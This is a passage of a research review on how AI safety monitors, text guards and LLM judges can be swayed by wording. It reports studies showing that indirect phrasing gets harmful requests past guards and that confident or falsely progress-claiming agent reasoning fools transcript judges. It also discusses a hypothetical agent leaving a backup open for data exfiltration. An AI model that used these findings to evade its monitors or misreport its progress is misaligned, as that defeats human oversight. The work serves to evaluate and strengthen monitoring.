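A planted signal tests whether the monitor reads its evidence at all. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used one to interpret a poor result. Natural language autoencoders include a model that writes an English explanation of another model's activations. A monitor was given the explanation and had to pick the true description of a conversation from a line-up where the false descriptions differed from it by one or two claims. Its AUROC, calculated within each line-up, was only 0.615. The explanations might have lacked the necessary detail, or the monitor might have ignored them.

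Denamganaï then added a nonsense word to the true description and a line to the evidence saying that the word was important. AUROC rose to 0.976 for the monitor that read explanations and was 0.990 for one that read the conversation itself. Both monitors were apparently using their evidence, so the earlier poor result came from what the explanations contained. But this check is easy, and a monitor could pass it and still miss a subtle claim.

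The same study gave each monitor the evidence from a different conversation. The monitor that read explanations still scored 0.563, because it could partly detect the edited descriptions without the right evidence. Giving it the correct evidence closed only 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score. For another monitor, which compared the descriptions with the activations directly, the correct evidence closed 17.7% of the corresponding gap. When Denamganaï paraphrased the true descriptions, that figure fell to 2.4%, which was indistinguishable from zero, so most of the monitor's apparent preference for the true claims was a preference for their original wording.

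Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested sensitivity and stability together in *OwlSight*. They trained a small language model, OwlSight, to read another model's chain of thought and judge whether it shows a behaviour described in an instruction, such as sabotage. They then kept the reasoning fixed and replaced the instruction with one about something the reasoning did not show. The monitor gave the correct instruction the higher score in 94.0% to 100% of pairs, depending on the type of behaviour. Rewording the instructions changed these shares by at most 3 percentage points.

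OwlSight was therefore using its instructions and did not depend on their exact phrasing. But the rewording consisted of three small fixed substitutions, such as "if" for "when", in the monitoring instruction. It did not change the agent's text, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent's tone would mislead the monitor. Ranking pairs correctly is also easier than raising alarms correctly. For sabotage, OwlSight ranked 99.1% of pairs correctly, yet its average score was 1.00 with the correct instruction and 0.83 with the wrong one. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged most of these transcripts under either instruction.

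Weng and colleagues tested judges both by rewording the policy and by changing its substance, because a judge that ignored its policy would never be affected by a rewording. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

### When the rewrites are at fault

In a separate test, Yan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the reasoning so that signs of the relevant behaviour were less explicit. They scored monitors from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of cases of the behaviour a monitor detects by the share of other cases it correctly passes. OwlSight's average score over 11 categories fell from 69.57 to 63.47. Its score for sycophancy (here, giving way to a user or an authority) fell from 74.67 to 34.02.

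The drop for sycophancy could mean that OwlSight depended on particular phrases, or that the rewrites removed evidence. The main evidence of sycophancy is often a model's remark that it chose an answer because an expert recommended it, and a rewrite that makes this remark less explicit may remove that evidence. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve the meaning, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it did.

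Automatic checks of meaning are not reliable enough to settle it either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that all their rewrites scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity to the originals on one common measure. Scores on a stricter measure of factual consistency ranged from 0.895 to 0.982 and were lowest for the less confident versions. Removing the hedging and emphatic expressions raised that lowest score to 0.935, so part of the apparent change in content was the intended change in style. Denamganaï found a clearer failure, in which a model built to detect whether one sentence implies another gave a 97.6% confidence score to the mistaken conclusion that a description of a "reality-shifting" adventure implied one of a "time-traveling" adventure.

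Human annotators can do better. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare policy rewrites with the originals on six aspects of meaning, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof, and accepted a rewrite only if all three agreed that all six matched. About 97% passed the first time, and the team replaced the others until every rewrite passed. But safety policies are fairly short, and checking hundreds of long agent transcripts as thoroughly would take far more work.

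Rewriting models also have their own style and make changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (2024) describes this problem in tests of reward models, which score texts so that developers can train other models on the scores. One example measures the effect of starting a text with a vowel. The original started with a vowel, contained typos and scored −7.6. A rewrite without the initial vowel scored −5.6, which made the vowel appear to lower the score. But the rewriting model had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference.

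*RATE* compares rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, so that both versions have been through the same model. This correction may show that some of the bias towards long answers that earlier tests found in reward models came from the tests themselves. The equivalent precaution in testing a monitor is to have one model write both the blunt and the gentle version of a transcript, so that a rewrite is never compared with an untouched original.

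### When the label is unclear

Measuring recall requires labels, unlike counting flips, and a careless labelling method can be as sensitive to wording as the monitor. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* used phrase matching to decide whether a model had answered a harmful request. The researchers then read the openings of twelve replies that this method had counted as answers and one of the monitors had flagged. Two were refusals that didn't use any of the listed phrases, about half were hedged or sanitised, and only three or four complied outright.

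Labels are even harder to assign for misalignment classifiers, LLM monitors that look for intentional misbehaviour. Suppose an agent sets up a database and leaves a backup open to the internet. If the agent writes in its chain of thought that an open backup will be handy for copying the data out later, most readers would call this deliberate. Without that remark, the same tool calls look like a common mistake. A monitor that flags only the version with the remark is responding to evidence of intent rather than style. Nobody can be sure it was wrong to pass the other version, because that transcript no longer shows what the agent intended.

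A classifier that looks for signs of intent is difficult to test by searching for transcripts that it misses. The easiest way to lower its score is to remove those signs, so the search produces ambiguous transcripts instead of clear failures. A monitor that looks for a concrete outcome, such as data leaving the company, is easier to test. Researchers can run the agent in an isolated copy of the system and check whether the data left, whatever the agent wrote about it.

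When a test depends on judging intent, researchers can use only transcripts that several people independently label the same way. That gives cleaner labels but leaves out the cases where sabotage most resembles an honest mistake. Weng and colleagues kept both clear and ambiguous transcripts and counted them separately. They drew 300 transcripts from a collection in which each is labeled under a strict standard and a lenient one, and treated a transcript as ambiguous if its two labels differed. Between 18% and 43% of the verdict changes they observed, depending on the judge, were on clear transcripts after an equivalent rewording of the policy. They regard these figures as upper bounds, because moving an exception to the start of a policy may change which rule seems most important, even if every rule stays the same.

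## Do safety filters mistake blunt wording for harm?

Text guards are the easiest monitors to test with matched rewrites, because the texts are short. The guards in these tests classified single requests, not agent transcripts. They flagged blunt harmful requests far more often than indirect requests for the same thing. They also flagged some harmless requests that contained alarming words, but the number depended heavily on the guard, its threshold and the test set.

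### The same request in three wordings

The main evidence comes from Karne, who took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared each at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with no softening. Karne used each original request for the level it fit and had a language model write the other two versions. Two models then checked that all three versions asked for the same thing and that each level was more explicit than the last.

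Two people also checked a sample of 100 sets. They judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, respectively, and rated the indirect version least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with the 17% expected by chance. So the contrast between the indirect version and the other two is well supported, but the contrast between direct and blunt is less certain.

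Karne ran four text guards on every version and set each guard's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chatbot prompts. Three are fairly small classifiers. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is a much larger model that reasons about a written policy before it classifies the text.

| Share of harmful requests flagged | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
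| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Length can't explain the pattern by itself. The direct versions are the shortest, but the blunt ones drew the most flags.

The blunt versions could also state that an act is illegal or whom it would hurt, and a stated intention is closer to substance than to style. The direct versions avoid this, so comparing them with the indirect versions is the fairer test, and at least three-quarters of each guard's increase occurred between those two. Even this comparison may not isolate style, because an indirect request may include a setting or a reason for asking, and a reason is a claim. The checks on meaning reduce that problem but don't remove it.

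### What the model answered

A guard that flags a request adds little if the model behind it would have refused anyway. Karne therefore sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, a Google chat model, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

So the guards were weakest on the wording that Gemma was most willing to answer. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of these through, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. With a second target model, Qwen3-32B, there were 470 such requests, and the best guard let 195 through.

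Even among the indirect versions, the guards caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones, and Qwen3Guard caught 55% and 26%. For gpt-oss-safeguard the difference was small, at 63% and 55%. This comparison is weaker evidence about wording because it compares different requests, and Gemma may have answered the less serious ones. Karne split the requests into eight kinds of harm and found that the guards together caught refused requests more often in every kind, but requests for the same kind of harm can still differ in severity.

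Karne's explanation is that the model and the guards both use explicitness as a shortcut for detecting harm. Measurements inside Gemma and Qwen3Guard fit this explanation. Karne found the direction in each system's activations that separates known harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measured how far along it each request lay. The softer versions that Gemma answered lay closer to the harmless end than the blunt versions of the same 344 requests, by an average of 3.8 standard deviations in Gemma and 2.1 in Qwen3Guard. Monitors that read Gemma's activations showed the same weakness on the requests it answered.

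### Is an indirect request a milder one?

Karne tested whether the indirect requests asked for something milder, in which case Gemma may have been right to answer them and the guards right to let them through. Two automated graders compared Gemma's answers with the original requests instead of the softened wording. For 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who read about 200 of the answers were harsher. One judged that all of them gave usable help with the original request, and the other judged that 97% did.

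The softer requests therefore got much the same help. People who write that way don't necessarily intend harm. In real traffic, roundabout questions about crime may come from novelists or worried parents more often than blunt demands do, and a guard can't identify the sender. But the guard's job is to decide whether a request should reach the model, and a harmful answer contains the same information whoever receives it.

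Guards can miss implied harm that people recognise. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, compared guards with people on instructions for a robot in a simulated kitchen. Each task was ordinary, such as turning on a stove, and only the reason attached to it was harmful. Three guards flagged 92% to 98% of the bluntly stated reasons but at most 6% of the implied ones. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the implied reasons.

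The people did raise some false alarms, labelling 10% of the harmless controls harmful, while the guards flagged none. The guards' thresholds came from chatbot traffic, which might have put the guards at a disadvantage. But when Karne and Balaji reset the thresholds on harmless robot instructions, allowing 1% to 3% false positives, between 50% and 90% of the runs with an implied harmful reason still ended with the task done and no flag. The study is small, with 51 reasons and five tasks, and it isn't an independent replication, since Karne worked on both studies. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the guards miss indirect requests because the intent is invisible.

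### Why AUROC hides the gap

WildGuard flagged only 54% of the indirect requests, yet its AUROC on them was 0.96. AUROC is the average share of harmless prompts that each request outscores, so a request that outscores 95% of them contributes 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. But with a 1% false positive rate, the guard flags a request only if it outscores about 99% of harmless prompts. Softer wording can move hundreds of requests from just above that threshold to just below it and barely change the AUROC.

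The harmless prompts also affect how hard the comparison is, because most ordinary chatbot prompts look nothing like a harmful request, even a softly worded one. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made the comparison harder by rewording 2,248 requests so that the harmful ones looked more acceptable and the harmless ones more suspicious. In 236 cases, they changed one or two words of a harmless instruction to sound violent or criminal. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 1.000 on ordinary test items and 0.811 on the reworded set. The two sets contain different requests, so rewording may not account for the whole drop, but the result comes from a separate team and is consistent with Karne's.

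Lowering the threshold catches some of the missed requests. At a 10% false positive rate, WildGuard let through 39 of Karne's 344 requests instead of 177, though Llama Guard 3 still let through 272. Few operators could tolerate so many false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, closer to the share of transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag, WildGuard let through 298 and Qwen3Guard let through all 344.

### Why a second filter helped little

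Operators often combine monitors, hoping one will catch what another misses. Karne paired WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard and counted a request as flagged if either guard flagged it. With each guard at its own 1% threshold, the pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that same false alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so adding WildGuard helped very little.

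When both thresholds were raised so that the pair flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 163 requests, slightly more than the single guard. Karne tried all 21 pairs of seven monitors, three of which read Gemma's activations. At the same 1% limit, flagging a prompt whenever either monitor in a pair flagged it never beat using the best single monitor. Averaging the two scores helped one pair, which missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184.

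Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than independent errors would predict. Shared misses explain only part of the result, though. If the errors of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been independent, the expected number of misses would have been

344 × (share missed by WildGuard) × (share missed by gpt-oss-safeguard) ≈ 149,

with both at their stricter thresholds. That is barely better than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Most of the benefit of a second guard went on paying for its false alarms.

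The calculation may also understate how much the guards have in common. All 344 requests got past Gemma once their wording was softened, so the whole set has the soft wording that weakens every guard. This shared weakness mainly lowers each guard's recall across the set and has less effect on which particular requests it misses.

### Adding bluntness without changing the text

Rewriting a request changes many things at once, however careful the checks. Karne therefore tried changing Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text alone, a technique called steering. For half the requests, Karne recorded the guard's activations on the indirect and blunt versions and averaged the difference between them. This gives a direction, *e*, that represents the move from indirect to blunt wording, and a typical distance, *s*. Karne then took indirect requests from the other half, restricted to those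 that Gemma had answered, and replaced each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *α s e*,

where *α* sets the strength. At *α* = 1, the push is as large as the average move from indirect to blunt.

Three other versions of the push served as checks. The first removed the part of *e* that lay along the guard's harm direction. The second used a direction learned from 450 harmless prompts, which Karne had also rewritten at three levels of explicitness. The third pushed in a random direction by the same amount.

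| Strength of push | Bluntness direction | Harm part removed | Learned from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

At half strength, the bluntness push raised the flag rate from 26% to 91%. The random push barely changed it, so disturbing the guard does not by itself explain the increase.

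Pushing the requests along the direction learned from harmless prompts raised the flag rate to 70% at half strength and 96% at full strength. It also moved them along the guard's harm direction about as far as the original push did. Karne's main direction was learned from harmful requests, whose blunt versions may make the harm more apparent, so the original push could have added harm as well as bluntness. Harmless prompts contain no harm to add, so the results with their direction suggest that what Qwen3Guard represents as harm overlaps with plain bluntness.

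Karne's experiment used one guard and one intervention, and Karne treats it as consistent with the other results, not as proof of them. Removing a single direction can't rule out that information about harm remains elsewhere in the activations. The push also acted on eight layers at once, which may not resemble what happens when the guard reads real text. Retraining made the guard less dependent on wording, which gives some independent support.

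Karne reports steering only for harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the same steering would make the guard flag a recipe. Blunt wording alone rarely seems to get a harmless request flagged. At the thresholds Karne used, the four guards flagged between 0% and 4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which are plainly worded and each contain a word such as "kill". Bluntness probably raises the score of a request whose subject already looks suspicious, without making an ordinary request look dangerous.

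### Harmless requests with alarming words

Other tests produced many more false alarms. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (*Safety Reconstructed*, 2026) ran guards at their default thresholds on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 20% and Llama Guard 3 only 5%. But Llama Guard 3 also missed more of the indirect requests in Karne's test than the other two, so its low false-alarm rate doesn't show that it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

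Lek and colleagues separately tested harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on AI models. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard raised more false alarms as the number of such words increased. The team was presenting its own guard, which raised none on that test and wrongly flagged 12% of PHTest.

Why would WildGuard flag no harmless prompts in XSTest and nearly a quarter in PHTest? The thresholds differed, but the form of the prompts may matter too. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that predict the label in WildGuard's training data. They scored each word *w* for each label *y* by

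LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) · log [ *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) ],

which is high when a word is common and makes the label more likely than usual. The strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe examples tended to be questions, while harmful ones tended to be instructions that began with words like "Write" or "Create".

Harmless prompts in XSTest resemble the safe training examples. About 29% of their words are on the list of words associated with safety, compared with 33% in the training data. OR-Bench also mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that guards tend to flag, but only 15% of the words in its harmless prompts are on the list. Of the prompts WildGuard flagged, 98.4% were harmful in XSTest, compared with 39.9% in OR-Bench. The comparison is rough because these figures also depend on how many harmful prompts each set contains. Still,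 a guard may do well on XSTest partly because the harmless prompts there are questions.

The team also tested vocabulary without any request, using meaningless lists of words drawn at random from the 100 most strongly associated with harm. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally rejected these harm-related lists more often than lists of random words, and more often as the number of words grew. Nobody sends a chatbot such lists, so the test is little help in estimating how often false alarms occur in practice. But it shows that vocabulary can trigger a rejection even when the text expresses no intent.

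Words associated with harm also help guards classify prompts correctly. To reduce the influence of these words, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled each prompt, which keeps its words but destroys most of its meaning, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At the strongest setting, the share of WildGuard's flags that were correct rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, averaged over six benchmarks. But the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%, so some of its correct flags had depended on the same words as its false alarms.

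In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) review a sample of their very small guard's mistakes on five benchmarks and find both kinds of error. GLiGuard, which was trained on the same data as WildGuard, flagged the question "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about the least enjoyable part of family gatherings as hate. They attribute the false alarms to words like "charge" and "punish", which sound harmful out of context. It also passed harmful requests that only implied their aim or were part of a long story.

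The review gives examples but no rates, so it can't show how common either error is. Zaratiana and colleagues also argue that many apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark. For example, the benchmark labelled a request to find a hit man as safe, and GLiGuard flagged it. They conclude that GLiGuard's actual false positive rate is lower than its benchmark scores suggest. They developed GLiGuard, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the example is hard to dispute.

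Other disagreements came from testing messages without the rest of their conversations. One benchmark labels the question "Are you doing well today?" unsafe because annotators judged the conversation it came from. GLiGuard received only the question, without the context any guard would need to find the harm, and passed it.

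## Does presentation sway language models that judge other models?

Language models that judge other models respond to presentation, but the size of the effect varies widely with the judge and the cue. A large model that receives written instructions and can reason before it answers might be better than a small text guard at ignoring tone. Researchers have tested how presentation affects judgments of the safety of chatbot replies, the quality of research papers, the work of call-centre staff and the success of web agents. None of these tasks is the same as spotting misbehaviour in a transcript, so the results are only indirect evidence about LLM monitors.

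### Apologies and safety verdicts

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 LLM judges which of two chatbot replies was safer, using 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. They altered the replies by adding an apology at the start, citing a fake source, ending with an offer of other help, or having a language model reword the reply at greater length.

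One test paired each reply with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The score was the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. Another test compared replies from two different models, as developers do to learn which model is safer. The researchers altered all of one model's replies and measured how much its win rate changed.

| Alteration | Reply against its own copy: range across judges (median) | One model against another: range across judges (median) |
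|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 (+48) | −8 to +15 (+6) |
| Fake source | −48 to +2 (−7) | −8 to 0 (−5) |
| Greater length | −25 to +8 (−5) | −2 to 0 (−1) |
| Offer of other help | −17 to +10 (0) | −1 to +2 (0) |

The figures are in percentage points, and positive ones mean the alteration made replies look safer. The apology had by far the largest effect. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer than the original, and adding apologies to one model's replies raised that model's win rate by 15 points. But Command R Plus's judgments barely changed in either test, and Command R rated apologetic replies less safe.

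Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies tend to accompany safe replies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the judges rely on this correlation as a shortcut, much as the toxicity classifiers relied on theirs. But the researchers tested only the judges' verdicts and did not trace the bias to any training data.

The apology also changed more than style, because it came with a statement that the chatbot could not answer, even though the reply then did. The fake source added a new claim too. Greater length and the offer of help are closer to pure style, and they hardly affected the comparison between models. The study is therefore better evidence that judges respond to the outward signs of a refusal than that they respond to tone.

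Comparing a reply with a copy of itself magnifies small preferences, because the apology is the only difference between them. When the replies came from different models, real differences in safety usually outweighed the apology. Still, a 15-point shift could easily reverse the ranking of two models that are about equally safe. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain that shift. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs again, it changed 5.7% of its votes, but those changes mostly cancelled out and win rates moved by only half a point.

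The judges agreed with the human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, and those that agreed more often were not reliably less sensitive to the alterations. Larger models generally agreed more with the annotators, but they were not consistently harder to sway.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried a majority vote among several judges. Their best jury had three members, chosen for their agreement with people, robustness and opposing biases. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the two replies still affected it. The researchers picked its members using results from the same tests, so it might do less well on new replies.

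All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The studies of peer review used much newer models, but asked them to judge quality instead of safety.

### Confident and hedged research papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave six AI reviewers the confident and hedged versions of their 504 conference papers, one version at a time. The reviewers scored each paper out of 10, and the researchers counted a score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

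| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

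All six models favoured the confident versions, each by a statistically significant margin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred them about seven times as often as the hedged ones. For roughly one paper in five, the model's decision to accept depended on the confident wording.

Ranking the reviewers by how often they changed their decisions would be misleading. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed a decision, but only because they scored nearly every paper well above the threshold. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 25.2% of its decisions, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its changes went in both directions. It also changed 22.0% of its decisions between versions that imitated native and non-native English, although its scores favored neither. Gemini's scores varied a good deal even when it reviewed the same paper again, so most of its changed decisions were probably noise.

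The effect came mainly from a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. In a further test with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect, significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changes in content could explain a small part of the penalty, since the hedged versions scored lowest on the automatic check of factual consistency.

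None of the reviewers showed a significant preference between native-style and non-native-style English. To check that the rewrites differed enough to sway a biased reviewer, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. These reviewers then preferred the native versions by ratios between 2.2 and 6.8, so the earlier lack of preference seems real, at least for this fairly subtle difference.

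Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording and the closest agreement with human reviewers, so someone who chose an AI reviewer by its agreement with people would have picked the one most easily swayed by confidence. On the original papers, its scores matched human reviewers' scores slightly better than those reviewers' scores matched one another.

### Six aspects of rhetoric

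*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which aspects of presentation matter most. Two language models rewrote 120 conference papers in opposite directions on each of six aspects, for example to make claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. Five AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers. The average score gaps between the two directions, across all reviewers and both rewriting models, were as follows:

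| Aspect of presentation | Average gap in score |
|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | 0.01 |

These shifts are modest on a 10-point scale, but papers often score close to the acceptance threshold. The share of reviews that recommended at least a weak acceptance differed by 13 percentage points for emphasis on evidence, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. For novelty and scope, cautious wording hurt papers more than assertive wording helped them, which fits the penalty for hedging.

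Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the methods, results and limits of the evidence, but allowed them to change captions, tables and the presentation of some numbers. They did not require each rewritten sentence to mean the same as the original. The three aspects with the largest effects are also the closest to substance. Drawing attention to a comparison may help a reviewer find real evidence, and a broader statement of scope can easily become a broader claim. Changes to vocabulary and sentence structure, the clearest examples of style, made almost no difference.

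They also tried a stricter prompt that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The reviewers scored every version of a paper more harshly, and the average fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but they were no less sensitive to rhetoric. Averaged over the six aspects, the gap between the two directions was 0.27 with the standard prompt and 0.34 with the strict one. For emphasis on evidence, it grew from 0.46 to 0.72.

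### Politeness and empathy in call centres

Call centres use language models to check how staff handle customers. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee greeted the customer. The researchers changed one feature of a transcript at a time and used another model to check that the meaning stayed the same.

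Four of the 13 features concerned style: directness, politeness, formality and the intensity of expressed empathy. The others included the employee's name, religion and past ratings. Across all the features, between 5.4% and 13.0% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, changes in formality flipped about 7% of verdicts and changes in empathy about 8%.

Those style effects are hard to interpret. Changing the employee's apparent gender, through names and pronouns, also flipped about 7% of verdicts. These rates include any flips that would occur on identical text, so some flips probably reflect general instability. Some of the style flips may be correct, because call centres ask whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern, and a warmer reply can be better evidence that they did.

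Information about the employee's past performance had a larger effect than any of the style changes, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts. Larger models were generally steadier, but a model's accuracy did not predict how steady it was. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

### Which cues recur

Confident wording had the most consistent effect of any cue. AI reviewers in both peer-review studies favoured assertive over cautious wording, though some did so more strongly than others. Length, complex vocabulary and non-native phrasing had little effect on the overall verdict.

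LLM judges seem to respond most to wording that resembles evidence for the question they are judging. Apologies suggest a refusal when the question is safety, and confidence suggests strong results when the question is scientific merit. If LLM monitors behave similarly, words that suggest guilt or secrecy could affect them more than general politeness. This is a guess based on other tasks, and the same cue may have the opposite effect in monitoring. An apology made a chatbot's reply look safer, but in an agent's report it could look like an admission.

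### Confident reasoning in agent transcripts

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closest to replicating the work of an LLM monitor, because its judges read the transcript of an agent's whole run, including its actions, screenshots and chain of thought. Nine judges decided whether agents had succeeded at web tasks such as shopping and booking, based on 800 transcripts covering 659 tasks.

A language model rewrote the chain of thought but not the actions and screenshots, which determine whether the task succeeded, so the correct verdict could not change. A false positive in this study is a failed run that the judge calls a success. The comparable mistake for a safety monitor is a false negative, where it fails to flag a bad run, because in both cases a bad run is accepted.

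Some rewrites changed only how the reasoning sounded. More confident reasoning raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more deliberate-sounding reasoning had a smaller effect. Other rewrites added misleading content. False claims of progress raised the rate by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. GPT-4o's rate rose from 29% to 56%, and it changed 42% of its original failure verdicts to success.

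Only the first kind of rewrite tests whether style sways the judge. A false claim of progress changes what the agent asserts, so a judge that accepts it has made a serious error by failing to check the claim against the actions and screenshots, rather than by responding to tone.

Even the smaller effect may partly reflect changes in content. The rewriting model was told not to add claims, but the paper's example of confident reasoning describes the agent's search settings as correct, which the original did not. That is close to a new claim, so the 5-to-10-point rise is better read as an upper estimate of the effect of tone.

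An earlier pilot in the same study produced larger numbers but is weaker evidence about style. Two live agents, built on the same model, attempted 50 tasks and succeeded at nearly the same rate. Judges overestimated the success of the more confident agent by 19.6 and 22.9 points. But that agent also had instructions to present problems as minor, which could have affected what it did as well as how it wrote.

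### Why a good baseline score was no protection

Most of the nine judges had similar F1 scores on the original transcripts. F1 combines the share of real successes a judge recognises with the share of its success verdicts that are right. The judges differed far more in how they responded to the rewrites. *Gaming the Judge* gives enough figures to compare four of them.

| Judge | F1 on original transcripts | Original false positive rate | Rise after false claims of progress | Rise with a warning in the prompt |
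|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.81 | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had the same F1 score, but false claims affected GPT-4o more than three times as much. GPT-4o passed nearly twice as many failures, but its F1 score was no lower because it also recognised more of the real successes (92%, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4). Among these four judges, those that passed more failures to begin with were generally swayed more. The original false positive rate may therefore be a better guide than F1 to how easily a judge is swayed, though four judges are too few to be sure.

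The judges may have made some of these errors because they read screenshots poorly and relied on the text instead, but this does not explain most of the problem. When GPT-4o received written captions in place of screenshots, false claims of progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with the images.

### What warnings, rubrics and extra votes achieved

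The warning in the table told judges to base their verdict on the actions and screenshots, because the agent's reasoning might be wrong or misleading. It helped every judge, but Pixtral-12B only slightly. A rubric that first listed each task's requirements also helped some judges, though less consistently. With either remedy, several judges still had increases of 10 points or more. *Gaming the Judge* reports these results only for false claims of progress, so they don't show whether a warning or a rubric reduces the effect of tone.

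Extra votes reduced the effect of tone. GPT-4o judged each transcript several times and took the majority verdict. With 4 votes, confident reasoning raised its false positive rate by roughly 23% relative to the original rate, and with 32 votes the increase fell to 15%. The increase from false claims of progress fell only from about 93% to 84%. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved when it had more room to reason, up to a point. Voting can help when a change of tone makes a firm verdict doubtful, but it helps less if a judge believes the same false claim nearly every time.

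Strong warnings, or removing the chain of thought, cut the rate of reversed verdicts by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but also lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by 10 to 20 percentage points. According to the study, these remedies mostly make judges stricter, not better at telling success from failure. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with their strict prompt for peer review.

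Removing the agent's reasoning prevents the style of that reasoning from affecting the verdict. But the share of real successes that o4-mini recognised then fell by about 13 points, probably because the reasoning had helped it interpret the agent's actions. The loss could be worse for a misbehaviour monitor, which may have no other evidence of what the agent intended.

### From failed tasks to misbehaviour

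Task success is easier to define than misbehaviour. A booking either has the right dates or doesn't, and the screenshots usually show which. Misbehaviour can depend on intent, and the agent's own words are often part of the evidence of intent.

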